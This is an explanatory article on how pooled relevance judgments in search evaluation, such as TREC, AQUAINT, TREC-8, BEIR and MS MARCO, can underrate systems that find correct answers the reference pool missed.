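# Evaluating systems that find correct answers outside the evaluators' reference pool

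## How a reference pool is built and how it scores what lies outside it

A reference pool is a set of answers that evaluators collect and judge once, then use to score other systems, including systems built after the judging. Researchers have tested search engines this way for decades. Evaluators also use reference pools where checking every possible answer would take too much work or where nobody knows the full list. Examples include trials of medical tests, literature searches for medical reviews, question sets for language models, software testing, and audits that look for hidden behaviours in AI models.

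A shared pool saves labour and lets different groups compare results. But nobody has checked the answers outside it, and the usual scoring rule counts them as wrong, so a system can lose marks for finding correct answers that earlier systems missed. Search researchers met this problem early and worked out how it affects scores.

### From complete judging to pooling

A search engine test needs a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what a searcher wants to know) and relevance judgments (recorded decisions on which documents answer which topic). This design, still called the Cranfield method, comes from experiments that the librarian Cyril Cleverdon ran at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1960s. According to *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010), Cleverdon took about 200 recent papers and asked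 their authors to write down the question each paper addressed and to rate the paper's references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Those references became the documents. Students then checked every document against every question and took any further candidates back to the authors. According to Stanford NLP's *Standard test collections*, the finished collection had 1,398 abstracts, 225 queries and a judgment for every pair (nearly 315,000 in all), so no system tested on it could return a document that the judges had not considered.

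Complete judging became impractical as document collections grew. Soboroff (2010), in *Test Collection Diagnosis and Treatment*, puts the practical limit at ten or twenty thousand documents. The last fully judged retrieval collection Soboroff knew of dates from late 1998 and had 43,000 documents and 60 topics. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Its standard collections hold 800,000 to 1 million documents and 50 topics, according to Voorhees (2007), in *TREC*. An assessor judges about two documents a minute. At that pace, judging 800,000 documents for each of 50 topics would require 40 million judgments and take one assessor about 42,000 eight-hour days.

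Judging a random sample would not work either. Relevant documents are so rare in a collection of this size that, as Voorhees points out, a sample small enough to judge would contain almost none.

In 1975 Karen Spärck Jones and C. J. van Rijsbergen proposed pooling, which means judging only the documents that a set of searches retrieves. At TREC the organisers send the documents and topics to research groups. Each group returns one or more runs, each containing one system's ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for every topic. For each topic, the organisers take the top documents from each run, usually 100 and in later years often 50, merge them into one set and delete the duplicates. They sort the set by document number so that the order doesn't show how any system ranked a document. One assessor, normally the person who wrote the topic, reads everything in the set and marks each document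 relevant or not. Under the TREC instructions, a document is relevant if any part of it is, however small. The assessor doesn't read documents outside the set, and the scoring software treats them as irrelevant.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents people must read. Sanderson gives an average of 1,464 judged documents per topic over TREC's first eight years, or about 73,000 judgments a year, which took just over 75 person-days. But pooling relies on the rule about unread documents, which Soboroff calls the pooling assumption, adding, "Clearly it is not true". Defenders of pooling need only a weaker claim, that a deep enough pool from good and varied systems should catch enough of the relevant documents to compare systems fairly, because search systems put the likeliest documents first.

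### Precision, recall and average precision

Three measures recur in this kind of evaluation. Write R for the number of relevant documents that exist for a topic.

- Precision at k = (relevant documents among the first k results) / k
- Recall = (relevant documents retrieved) / R
- Average precision = (sum of the precision at each rank that holds a relevant document) / R

Average precision is higher when a system ranks relevant documents earlier. A relevant document that the system never returns adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R, so it lowers the score. Mean average precision, the mean over all topics, became one of the main measures at TREC.

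Recall and average precision both depend on R, the total number of relevant documents. Evaluators can only count R from the pool, so it is too small whenever relevant documents lie outside. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, concluded from the TREC results that recall figures were too high for this reason. Precision at k doesn't have this problem for the runs that built the pool, as long as k does not exceed the pool depth, because an assessor has read every document in their top k. A later system's top k may include documents that no assessor has read.

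### Missing answers, wrong answers, biased answers

Early critics worried about wrong answers in the reference, because relevance is partly a matter of opinion and assessors often disagree. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, describes an experiment that tested how this disagreement affects comparisons between systems. It ranked the same runs under different combinations of three independent sets of judgments for 48 topics from the fourth TREC. The absolute scores changed, but the order of the systems stayed much the same. Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had reached a similar result decades earlier with three configurations of one search engine. According to Sanderson, their explanation was that assessors disagree mostly about documents low in the ranking, which carry little weight in most measures.

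*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) calls a collection biased when its judgments are a non-random sample of the truly relevant documents, so that it may rank some class of retrieval methods unfairly. Bias therefore depends on which relevant documents lack a judgment, while incompleteness depends only on how many do. A pool with half of the relevant documents can treat every system alike, while a pool with nine tenths of them can be badly unfair to a system that is good at finding the rest.

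### A worked example

Suppose six documents, A to F, answer a topic. The pooled systems found A, B and C, and nobody has judged D, E or F. A weak system returns A, x, B, y, C, where x and y are irrelevant. A strong system returns D, A, E, B, F.

| Measure | Weak, official | Strong, official | Weak, true | Strong, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Recall | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.833 |
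| Average precision | 0.756 | 0.333 | 0.378 | 0.833 |

The weak system has relevant documents at ranks 1, 3 and 5, where its precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/5. Dividing the sum, 2.267, by the three known relevant documents gives its official average precision of 0.756, while dividing by the six that exist gives 0.378. The strong system gets official credit only at ranks 2 and 4, with a precision of 1/2 each time, so its official average precision is 1/3, or 0.333. All five of its results are actually relevant, so its true precision is 1 at every rank and its true average precision is 5/6, or 0.833.

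The official scores rank the worse system higher on all three measures. Because of the missing judgments, the strong system gets no credit for D, E and F, and R is half what it should be, which doubles the weak system's average precision.

If the pool is the same size but holds A, D and E, then B, C and F are the unjudged documents. Half of the relevant documents are still missing from the pool, but each system now loses credit for two of them. Official precision at 5 falls to 0.2 for the weak system and 0.6 for the strong one. Both figures are 0.4 too low, so the gap between them is exactly right. The average precision scores, 0.333 and 1.0, are inaccurate but in the correct order. A pool that misses many relevant documents can still rank systems correctly if the systems lose similar amounts of credit.

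The ranking of the unjudged documents also affects the score. Voorhees argues in *What Gets Measured Gets Done* that a system is scored unfairly only if it finds enough new relevant documents and ranks them above the known ones. In the earlier example, where the pool is A, B and C, the strong system scored poorly because it ranked D first and E third. If it returned A, B, C, D, E instead, it would still get no credit for D and E, but its official average precision would be 1.0, well above the weak system's, and the two would tie on precision at 5.

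### How evenly the gaps fall in practice

The evidence from the early TREC collections was reassuring. Donna Harman, who headed TREC in its early years, examined documents at ranks 101 to 200, just below the cutoff for the pool. Sanderson reports that she found 11% more relevant documents in a sample from the second TREC and 21% more in the third, and that she thought these levels of completeness quite acceptable. Zobel then measured how missing documents could affect the score of a system that had not contributed to the pool. For each run, Zobel removed the relevant documents that only that run had contributed and rescored the run without them, a procedure now known as the leave-out-uniques test. The average run lost 2.2% of its score in the third TREC and 0.5% in the fifth. According to Voorhees's summary of the study, the additional relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across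 systems but very unevenly across topics.

These findings explain why search researchers came to tolerate incomplete judgments. A test collection is used to compare runs, so its judgments must be unbiased but need not be complete, according to NIST's *Incompleteness*. Completeness is one way to guarantee fairness, but it takes a lot of work.

However, the leave-out-uniques test can reveal only gaps that some pooled system filled. Buckley and colleagues note that if all the runs come from similar systems, they overlap heavily, and the test will detect no bias even where bias exists. Soboroff describes the extreme case, systems that retrieve relevant documents no pooled system finds, as "theoretically unmeasurable".

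Small pools can depend on individual groups enough to affect scores in the test. TREC built an Arabic collection in 2001 with runs from ten research groups. On 7 of its 25 topics, according to Soboroff, more than half of the relevant documents came from one group and no other, and 9 of the 28 runs lost more than 10% of their mean average precision in the test. If one of those groups had not taken part and had used the collection a year later, its official score would have been too low because the assessors had never seen some of the relevant documents it found. The coordinators mainly suspected the small number of groups and the diversity of their techniques. Diversity normally improves a pool, but with so few participants, only one group used each technique.

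Collecting more correct answers doesn't necessarily help either. In *Building Reusable Test Collections*, Voorhees examines a method that has the assessor judge documents from whichever run is currently yielding the largest number of relevant ones. On one topic with 324 known relevant documents, a single run had 98 of them in its top 100. With a budget of about 300 judgments per topic, the method used so many on that run instead of others that the run supplied a third of all the relevant documents gathered. The resulting reference contained many correct answers but was unfair to the systems that had found different ones. Voorhees advises aiming for an unbiased set of relevant documents even if a larger set is available.

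Researchers disagree about how much this matters when new systems are scored on old pools. In a 2010 survey of the field, Sanderson judged that studies had largely shown the fear of a biased sample to be unfounded. Büttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, had called pooling inherently biased against systems that did not contribute. Their experiments, which Sanderson describes, come closer than Zobel's to the case of a much stronger newcomer. When they removed the relevant documents that only one ordinary research group had found, the ranking of that group's runs changed only a little. The ranking changed more when they removed the relevant documents found only by manual runs, in which a person steers the search and usually finds the most. This is the pattern to expect if a pool is fair to systems like those that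 built it and less fair to better ones.

A system that finds relevant documents outside the judgments, or correctly ranks a document that the assessor got wrong, scores below its true quality. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) shows this as part of a broader argument that every answer key sets an upper limit on the performance it can measure. Some later measures, such as bpref, avoid counting unjudged documents as wrong, and others report an interval of possible scores, but neither approach shows whether the unjudged documents were relevant. Counting the missing answers is not enough either, because the same three missing documents can leave a ranking intact or reverse it. Anyone evaluating against a reference pool therefore needs to know what the reference missed and which systems that put at a disadvantage.

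## Two news search collections, one that missed relevant documents and one that held up

NIST built two collections of news articles, TREC-8 in 1999 and AQUAINT in 2005, each with 50 topics. AQUAINT's judgments favoured one kind of relevant document, which researchers noticed only because the pool included one unusual run. When assessors re-examined TREC-8 more than twenty years later using a new type of search system, they found few relevant documents that the original pool had missed, and adding them barely changed the ranking of systems.

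### What the leave-out-uniques test measures

The leave-out-uniques test estimates how much lower a run would have scored if it had been submitted after the judging. In Zobel's original version, the tester deletes the relevant documents that only one run contributed. But a research group often submits several similar runs, and a document that two of them find is not deleted. Buckley and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, which deletes every relevant document that only one group contributed.

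The deletion lowers average precision because the deleted documents now count as irrelevant, but it also shrinks R, the number of known relevant documents, which raises the score. Suppose a topic has eight known relevant documents and a run returns four of them at ranks 1 to 4. Its average precision is 4/8, or 0.5. If no other run found the documents at ranks 3 and 4, deleting them leaves a score of 2/6, or 0.33. If the run's unique finds are at ranks 1 and 3 instead, the two remaining documents have a precision of 1/2 each and the score is 1/6, or 0.17. Deleting unique finds near the top of the ranking lowers the score the most.

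Zobel's average falls of 2.2% and 0.5% were small, and the stricter version gave similar figures, 0.8% for TREC-8 and 1.1% for a web collection from the following year. Scores change by about this much when the assessors or topics change, so researchers treated the falls as noise and the collections as reusable. Two cross-language collections had larger average falls, of 6.3% and 8.0%. Buckley and colleagues advise caution with these two collections when a new run has many unjudged documents near the top.

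A small fall is weak evidence when all the pooled runs work in similar ways, because few relevant documents are then unique to one group, and the collection passes the test whether or not its judgments are biased. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) uses a related test with a similar limitation. It leaves out a team and counts how many of that team's documents would lack a judgment, and how many of those are relevant. The second count relies on existing human judgments, so it can't include relevant documents that nobody has read.

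### A run built from old answers

AQUAINT has 1,033,461 newswire stories. Two TREC tracks (parts of the annual evaluation, each with its own task) shared the collection in 2005. Both aimed to improve search on difficult topics, so they reused 50 topics on which systems had done badly with Disks 4&5, an older collection about half the size. Assessors had therefore judged the same 50 topics on both collections, which later allowed researchers to compare the relevant documents from each.

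NIST expected a good pool because 50 runs contributed to it, using many different retrieval methods. In some runs people had interacted with the search system, and others drew on the judgments from the older collection. The assessors read only the top 55 documents from each run, whereas the older collection had pools at least 100 deep. The shallower depth seemed acceptable because the runs were so varied and because Zobel, simulating shallower pools on early TREC collections, had found that quality suffered badly at a depth of 10 but not at 50.

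One of the fifty runs, sab05ror1, came from Chris Buckley of Sabir Research, who later led the 2007 study of the collection's bias. Buckley describes the method in *Looking at Limits and Tradeoffs*. For each topic, Buckley took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the older collection's relevant documents and weighted them equally. A program then raised and lowered each weight in turn to see whether average precision on the older collection improved. The finished queries scored 0.8995 there, close to perfect.

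On AQUAINT the same queries scored only 0.262, slightly above the median of the pooled runs and barely better than the 0.255 of Sabir's best run without the old judgments. Sab05ror1 was the best of all submitted runs on 9 of the 50 topics but very poor on some easy ones. It did badly on topic 433, for example, because the older collection had only 13 relevant documents for that topic. After the program had removed 70 of the query's 250 terms, those documents filled the top 13 ranks, and it stopped because the score could not improve further. That left 180 equally weighted terms, most of them common words. The resulting query scored 0.0002 on AQUAINT, while the best run scored 0.798.

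Of the 2,750 documents sab05ror1 sent to the pool (55 for each of 50 topics), 405 were relevant documents that no other run contributed, though nothing in its record marked it as a run the assessors particularly needed. No earlier run in TREC's main collections had such a high proportion of unique relevant documents. Earlier runs with many such documents tended to be among the best in their year, and usually a person had filtered their results, but nobody judged any AQUAINT documents while making sab05ror1. The 405 documents were spread over most of the topics, so one or two odd topics could not explain them.

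Without those documents, the run's mean average precision falls from 0.266 to 0.202, according to Buckley and colleagues. They call this a 23% drop, which fits the slightly lower starting score of 0.2623 in NIST's *Robust track results* better than 0.266. The next largest drop was 12%, for a University of Maryland run that people had helped produce and that scored highest in the pool. No other run lost more than 8%, and the average loss was 3.2%.

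That average alone would not have caused much concern. If Sabir had stayed out of the pool, the same 405 documents would have gone unjudged and the test would not have detected the omission. Anyone who later tried Buckley's method on AQUAINT would have seen a score of 0.202 and probably concluded that the method was poor.

### How documents with the title words filled the pool

Each TREC topic has a title of a few words, and sensible search systems rank documents containing those words near the top. Sab05ror1 relied on the vocabulary of older relevant documents instead. Buckley and colleagues suspected that this difference explained its unusual finds, and they defined a measure, titlestat, to check. For a topic with a given set of documents:

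titlestat = average, over the title words, of (documents in the set that contain the word) / (the smaller of the set's size and the number of documents in the whole collection that contain the word)

A value of 1 means that every document contains every title word, and 0 means that no document contains any of them. Suppose a topic has two title words and 100 relevant documents, of which 90 contain the first word and 50 contain the second. The titlestat is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7. The second part of the denominator handles rare words. If only 40 documents in the whole collection contain a word and 30 of them are in the set, the word counts as 30/40 instead of 30/100.

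The average over the 50 topics is 0.588 for the relevant documents in the older collection and 0.719 for those in AQUAINT. The AQUAINT value is higher on 48 of the 50 topics, and a difference this consistent would almost never arise by chance (p is about 6 in 10 billion).

AQUAINT's stories are also from a later period, the older collection includes some documents that are not news, and different assessors judged the two collections. Buckley and colleagues doubted that these differences affect how often a relevant document contains a title word. If anything, they expected more title words in the older collection, because its documents are longer. They concluded that AQUAINT has relevant documents with fewer title words and that most of these never reached the pool.

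This is an argument by elimination, but sab05ror1 provides direct evidence. The documents it retrieved had a titlestat of 0.388, compared with an average of 0.600 for the other runs. Its 405 unique relevant documents had a titlestat of 0.530, compared with 0.719 for all known relevant documents. So there were relevant documents with fewer title words, and 49 other runs had missed them.

This happened because of the collection's size. If 60 documents match a topic's title words well, a system lists these first, and a pool 100 deep has 40 places left for documents that treat the subject in other words. If the collection doubles in size, about 120 documents match the title words, and they fill all 100 places. The assessor then sees only documents that match the title words, although the system works exactly as before.

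Buckley and colleagues found this pattern when they calculated titlestat at each rank across all the runs. Titlestat fell with rank in both collections, but more slowly in AQUAINT. By rank 55 in the older collection, both titlestat and the chance that a document was relevant had dropped steeply. In AQUAINT both were still high at that rank, so many relevant documents lay below the point where the assessors stopped reading. The effect was just as common on topics with few relevant documents as on topics with many. Zobel's finding that a depth of 50 was enough therefore held only for collections of the size Zobel had studied.

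Buckley had already suggested in 2005 that obvious documents might dominate a pool that stays the same size while the collection grows. In the same paper, Buckley also worried that search systems were becoming more alike as they improved and might all be finding the same easy documents.

### Collections where every run searched for the title words

TREC's terabyte track raised both worries. Its 2004 and 2005 collections had 25 million web pages, every group had to submit a run using only the title words, and many groups cared more about speed than about new ways of searching. On average, a title word appeared in nearly nine out of ten known relevant documents. Even at rank 1,000, the retrieved documents had a titlestat of about 0.68, so getting past the title-word documents would have required far deeper pools than TREC could afford.

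Yet the 2005 collection did almost as well as AQUAINT on the leave-out-uniques test, with an average fall of 3.9%. The runs shared the bias of the judgments, so removing any one group's documents made little difference. No submitted run worked like sab05ror1, and Buckley and colleagues admit that their evidence of bias in these collections is circumstantial. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) adds a little more evidence. In 2006 the track's assessors judged a shallow pool and then a random sample of further documents, and the systems ranked somewhat differently on the sample than on the pool.

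A high titlestat does not prove bias either. A small web collection from 1999 had a titlestat of 0.850, while the TREC-8 news collection had 0.688 on the same topics. To check whether the web pool had missed relevant documents, Buckley and colleagues copied the sab05ror1 method. They built queries from the relevant news documents, ran them on the web pages and had an assessor judge the first 15 unjudged results for each topic. The assessor found fewer than one new relevant document per topic on average. This is better evidence than passing the leave-out-uniques test, because they deliberately searched for missing documents with a method unlike those that built the pool.

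The consequences for published research are limited. Unjudged relevant documents can only lower the score of the run that retrieves them, so a new method that beats older results on a biased collection is probably better. Comparisons among the runs that built the pool should also be reliable. But a good new method could appear to bring no improvement, and researchers could drop it. Buckley and colleagues give the example of a system that searches for concepts instead of particular words and so might retrieve many relevant documents that lack the title words.

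### Judging TREC-8 again

Systems of roughly that kind became common with transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They can match a query with a document that expresses the same idea in different words, so some researchers argued that collections from the 1990s would underrate them. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) tested this on TREC-8, a collection of about 525,000 documents, mostly news.

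The original pool took the top 100 documents from each of 71 runs, and assessors made 86,830 judgments. Voorhees and colleagues added five new runs. Two were baselines that used BM25, a standard formula for scoring documents by the query words they contain. One of these also expanded the query with terms from its own top results. The other three used transformers in the three main ways then current:

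- monoBERT reorders the results of a BM25 search.
- TCT-ColBERT turns queries and passages into lists of numbers and looks for the passages closest to the query.
- uniCOIL keeps the matching of individual words but learns how much weight each word should have.

Judging only the new runs' documents might have biased the judgments in their favour, so the researchers pooled the top 50 documents from each of the five new runs and 52 old TREC-8 runs that had not contributed to the original pool. They removed the documents that had already been judged and gave the rest to NIST assessors. The original assessors were no longer available, so the new ones first studied the old judgments to see how their predecessors had understood each topic. The new assessors did not know which system had retrieved which document.

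Only 3,842 documents remained to be judged, about 77 per topic. The assessors found 158 of them relevant, which added 3.3% to the 4,728 relevant documents in the original judgments. On 18 topics they found no new relevant documents. The increase was small largely because most of what the 57 runs returned in their top 50 already had a judgment. About 4% of the newly judged documents were relevant, not far below the 5.4% in the original pool.

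Voorhees and colleagues then ranked 134 runs (all 129 original submissions and the five new ones) with the old judgments and again with the expanded set. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of runs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Tau was 0.9933 for mean average precision, which means that only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs changed order, and 0.9991 for precision at 10.

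| Run | Mean average precision, old judgments | Rank | Mean average precision, expanded judgments | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best run with human help | 0.4692 | 1 | 0.4587 | 1 |
| Best automatic run | 0.3303 | 11 | 0.3262 | 11 |
| BM25 with query expansion | 0.2750 | 50 | 0.2721 | 50 |
| monoBERT | 0.2728 | 52 | 0.2721 | 51 |
| BM25 | 0.2515 | 76 | 0.2497 | 74 |
| uniCOIL | 0.2343 | 85 | 0.2325 | 84 |
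| TCT-ColBERT | 0.2209 | 96 | 0.2198 | 96 |

All of these scores fell slightly, because the increase in known relevant documents lowered each run's score more than its own new finds raised it. monoBERT and TCT-ColBERT gained the most, with 23 relevant documents each over all 50 topics. Results on single topics could still change a lot. On topic 432, which had 28 known relevant documents and gained four, monoBERT rose 53 places, although its average precision only went from 0.0022 to 0.0188.

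The table also shows the experiment's main weakness. The transformer runs differed from the runs that built the pool, but they were not better. Two of them scored below plain BM25, probably because the researchers had trained them on another collection and did not adapt them to news. A stronger system might find more of what the pool missed. Voorhees and colleagues accept that they can't rule out such a run, which they call "magical", without judging every document for every topic. They consider it unlikely, since it would have to find many new relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones on enough topics. The topic writers had also made trial searches and picked topics likely to have few relevant documents. These arguments are reasonable, but the experiment is good evidence only about systems of middling quality.

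### What human searchers added

Thirteen of the original TREC-8 submissions were manual runs, in which people steered the search. Researchers have long credited these runs for the collection's quality, because people easily think of other ways to express an idea. When NIST ran the leave-out-uniques test in 1999, the automatic runs' scores barely fell, probably because the manual runs had already found so many of the relevant documents. The organisers of NTCIR, a similar evaluation in Japan, ran their own manual searches to improve the pools for their first collections.

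Voorhees and colleagues tested whether transformers could have replaced these searchers. They deleted the 1,131 relevant documents that only manual runs had contributed, then built new pools from the five new runs and the unused automatic ones. The new pools contained fewer than 100 of the deleted documents. TCT-ColBERT found 50, monoBERT 22 and uniCOIL 17, while BM25 with query expansion found two. The transformers found some documents that word matching missed, but far fewer than the searchers had.

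Losing about 1,000 relevant documents, a fifth of the total, had little effect on the ranking. Tau was 0.9818 for mean average precision and 0.9964 for precision at 10. The automatic runs lost little credit because they had not ranked the lost documents in their top 100. The manual runs were so far ahead that they stayed on top with only the documents they shared with the other runs. It is therefore hard to argue that TREC-8 ranked the 2022 runs correctly because of its human searchers. The searchers' contribution matters more for a future system that searches as well as they did, because that system would find many of the same 1,131 documents and get no credit for them if they were missing.

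### Depth in proportion to the collection

The figures below come from Buckley and colleagues, except the number of judgments for TREC-8 news, which follows from the total that Voorhees and colleagues report. "Average fall" is the result of the leave-out-uniques test.

| Collection | Documents | Judged per topic | Share of collection judged | Judged documents that were relevant | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
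| TREC-8 news | 528,155 | 1,737 | 0.33% | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| TREC-8 small web | 250,000 | 950 | 0.38% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| AQUAINT | 1,033,461 | 756 | 0.07% | 17.4% | 3.2% |
| Terabyte 2004 | 25,000,000 | 1,189 | 0.005% | 18.3% | 9.6% |
| Terabyte 2005 | 25,000,000 | 906 | 0.004% | 23.0% | 3.9% |

AQUAINT had fewer judgments than TREC-8 news, both in total and relative to its size, so we can't tell from these two collections alone whether the number of judgments or the share of the collection judged matters more. The web collections make a better comparison. Assessors judged about as many documents per topic for the small web collection as for the 2005 terabyte collection, but those documents made up a share of the small collection roughly a hundred times larger. A deliberate search of the small collection found almost no missing relevant documents, while the available evidence suggests that the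 terabyte collection's pool contained little besides documents with the topics' title words.

Variety among the runs matters too, but it could not make up for AQUAINT's shallow pool. The AQUAINT runs were more varied than usual and some had human help, yet the judgments were still biased. The variety did let researchers discover the bias. TREC-8 had varied runs, successful human searchers and a pool deep enough to include documents beyond those that every system lists first.

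A high share of relevant documents in a pool can suggest that the assessors stopped too early, but it is unclear how high is too high. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) treats a query's judgments as sufficiently complete if no more than 40% were positive. AQUAINT averaged 17.4%, far below that limit. In TREC-COVID, a 2020 collection of research articles, almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant on some topics. Voorhees reports that rankings still stayed stable, partly because assessors had read about 1% of the collection for some topics.

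Evaluators can reach deeper with the same effort by choosing more carefully what to judge. In move-to-front pooling, the assessor reads down one run's list as long as it keeps yielding relevant documents, then switches to another run. Buckley and colleagues estimate that this would allow a depth of about 200 with the effort of an ordinary pool 100 deep, which is still too shallow for the largest collections. For the ClueWeb collections of web pages, *The Effect of Pooling and Evaluation Depth on IR Metrics* recommends measures that focus on the top few results over those that depend on recall. TREC-8 was one of the most expensive collections TREC ever built, and its half a million documents are few by current standards. Voorhees and colleagues concede that "use deep pools over highly effective runs" is not very practical advice for anyone building a new collection.

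## Neural search systems scored on labels from older systems

Neural search systems match texts by meaning, so they can connect a query about heart attacks with an article that mentions only "myocardial infarction." Dense retrieval, the method TCT-ColBERT used on TREC-8, represents texts with similar meanings as similar lists of numbers, so its results may share few words with the query. A pool built from the results of word-matching systems may not contain these documents.

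Re-judging TREC-8 turned up few relevant documents outside the original pool, but that pool was deep and the transformers tested were no better than older systems. Many newer collections have shallow pools or a single label per query, and researchers now use them to compare stronger systems.

### Scores for the first ten results

Most studies of neural search use nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives more credit for highly relevant documents and for relevant documents ranked near the top.

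- DCG@10 = sum over ranks i from 1 to 10 of (relevance grade at rank i) / log2(i + 1)
- nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / (the highest DCG@10 possible with the known relevant documents)

A document gets full credit at rank 1, 63% at rank 2 and 29% at rank 10. Hole@10 is the share of a system's first ten results that are unjudged and therefore earn no credit.

### Pools built from one type of system

In 2019 TREC started a Deep Learning track with large sets of training data, and neural systems took the top ten places in both of its tasks. Assessors had judged the top ten results of both neural and traditional runs. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) used these judgments to simulate a collection from before neural search. They built a pool from a random half of the traditional runs, scored the remaining runs on it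 and compared the resulting order of runs with the order under the full judgments. They did this for ten random splits, keeping each research group's runs on the same side, and then did the same with pools from half of the neural runs.

These are the average values of Kendall's tau for ranking passages by nDCG@10, where 1 means the same order as under the full judgments:

| Pool built from | Traditional runs | Neural runs | Both together |
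|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the traditional runs | 0.789 | 0.574 | 0.612 |
| Half of the neural runs | 0.890 | 0.874 | 0.881 |

Traditional pools ranked the neural runs poorly and tended to underestimate them. The results were worse for mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result. Its tau was 0.004 for the neural runs, so the traditional pools gave no useful information about which neural system was better.

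Part of the difference is probably due to pool size. The passage task had 11 traditional runs and 26 neural ones, so a traditional pool drew on five or six runs and a neural pool on thirteen. This would also explain why neural pools were better even at ordering traditional runs. Yilmaz and colleagues accept that more runs, and more varied ones, might have made the traditional pools more reliable. But size can't explain why the same traditional pools ordered traditional runs so much better than neural ones.

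### TREC-COVID before and after 980 extra judgments

The TREC-COVID pool came from many teams and covered an unusually large share of the collection's research articles. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) tested whether this pool was still unfair to neural systems in *BEIR*, a benchmark that combines 18 search datasets. Among the top ten results from each system they tested, they judged the 980 query-document pairs that had not been judged before. They followed the original guidelines and did not know which system had found which document.

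| System | How it searches | Hole@10 | nDCG@10 before | nDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + cross-encoder | neural reordering of BM25's top 100 | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| docT5query | BM25, with likely queries added to each document | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| ColBERT | compares number lists word by word | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25 | word matching | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE | dense retrieval | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
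| SPARTA | learned word weights | 12.4% | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| TAS-B | dense retrieval | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DeepCT | BM25 with learned word weights | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 |
| DPR | dense retrieval | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |

ANCE had originally scored just below BM25. Once the missing labels were added, it scored 0.067 above BM25 and rose from fifth place to a tie for second. Someone comparing only the original scores would have had no reason to replace BM25's word matching with ANCE.

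But Hole@10 doesn't predict how much a system's score will rise once its unjudged results are judged. TAS-B had more than twice as many holes as ANCE but gained slightly less, and it stayed well behind BM25. It tended to return very short documents, with a median length of 10 words compared with 160 for ANCE, and many of its unjudged results were evidently poor. A high Hole@10 means that a score is unreliable, but evaluators have to judge the documents to find out whether it is much too low.

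The best system in the table is also neural, but it had the fewest holes because it only reorders documents that BM25 has already retrieved. Its top ten therefore rarely includes documents the assessors hadn't seen. The disadvantage falls on systems that search the collection differently from the older ones.

### One labelled passage per query

MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with real queries from the Bing search engine, has far fewer judgments per query than a TREC collection. For each query, Bing retrieved documents and software extracted ten passages from them. An assessor looked at the ten together and labelled one that contained an answer, occasionally more than one, but was not asked to find every answer or the best one. Of the 6,980 queries in the public development set, 94% have a single labelled passage, and none has more than four. The leaderboard uses MRR@10,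 so for each query a system scores 1 if it ranks a labelled passage first, 1/2 if the highest-ranked one is second, and 0 if none is in the first ten.

Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, noticed while working on their own entry that a neural ranker's top passages often looked better than the labeled ones. They tested this with a publicly available ranker that was in 30th place by early 2021. It ranked the labeled passage first on 1,868 queries and another passage first on 5,112. For each of these 5,112 queries, a Mechanical Turk crowdworker saw the two passages side by side and chose the one that better answered the question. The workers chose the ranker's passage 2,996 times and the labeled passage 2,116 times.

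A hypothetical ranker that always put the labeled result first would have a perfect official score of 1. The real ranker scored 0.390 on the same queries, yet people would prefer its first result more often than the labeled one.

The workers were not very reliable. As a check, Arabzadeh and colleagues took the 1,868 queries where the ranker's first choice was the labelled passage, and had workers compare it with the ranker's second choice. Workers preferred the labelled passage about two thirds of the time, so if that passage was the best one, they chose wrongly in a third of cases. Random errors would pull any preference towards an even split, so they can't have produced the 59% majority for the ranker. A shared taste, such as for passages that read well on their own, could have. On a query about the steps of a waltz, the worker chose a general explanation over a labelled passage that referred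 to a diagram the reader couldn't see. Both passages were relevant, so the experiment shows which one people liked better but doesn't show that the label was wrong.

### A leaderboard with new labels

To see how this affected the leaderboard, Arabzadeh and colleagues obtained 16 of its runs, though not the leading one. For 500 random queries, they pooled the first passage from each of eleven runs, added the originally labeled passage, and had workers compare every pair of passages. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new label.

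| Run | Place among the 16, original labels | MRR@10 | Place, new labels | MRR@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.401 | 7 | 0.507 |
| B | 2 | 0.395 | 3 | 0.564 |
| C | 3 | 0.388 | 1 | 0.583 |
| F | 6 | 0.370 | 2 | 0.570 |
| I (the ranker from the first experiment) | 9 | 0.354 | 5 | 0.546 |

Kendall's tau between the rankings of the sixteen runs under the original and new labels was 0.65, so 21 of the 120 pairs of runs changed order. Nineteen of those pairs were among the ten highest-placed runs, which form only 45 pairs. The original labels could still separate strong systems from weak ones, but were a poor guide to which strong system was best. A system that always ranked the originally labeled result first would score only 0.332 with the new labels, lower than twelve of the sixteen runs.

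Unusually, Run C learned to rank passages instead of classifying each one as relevant or not. Arabzadeh and colleagues worried that researchers might have overlooked a promising approach because the official scores placed Run C behind two others.

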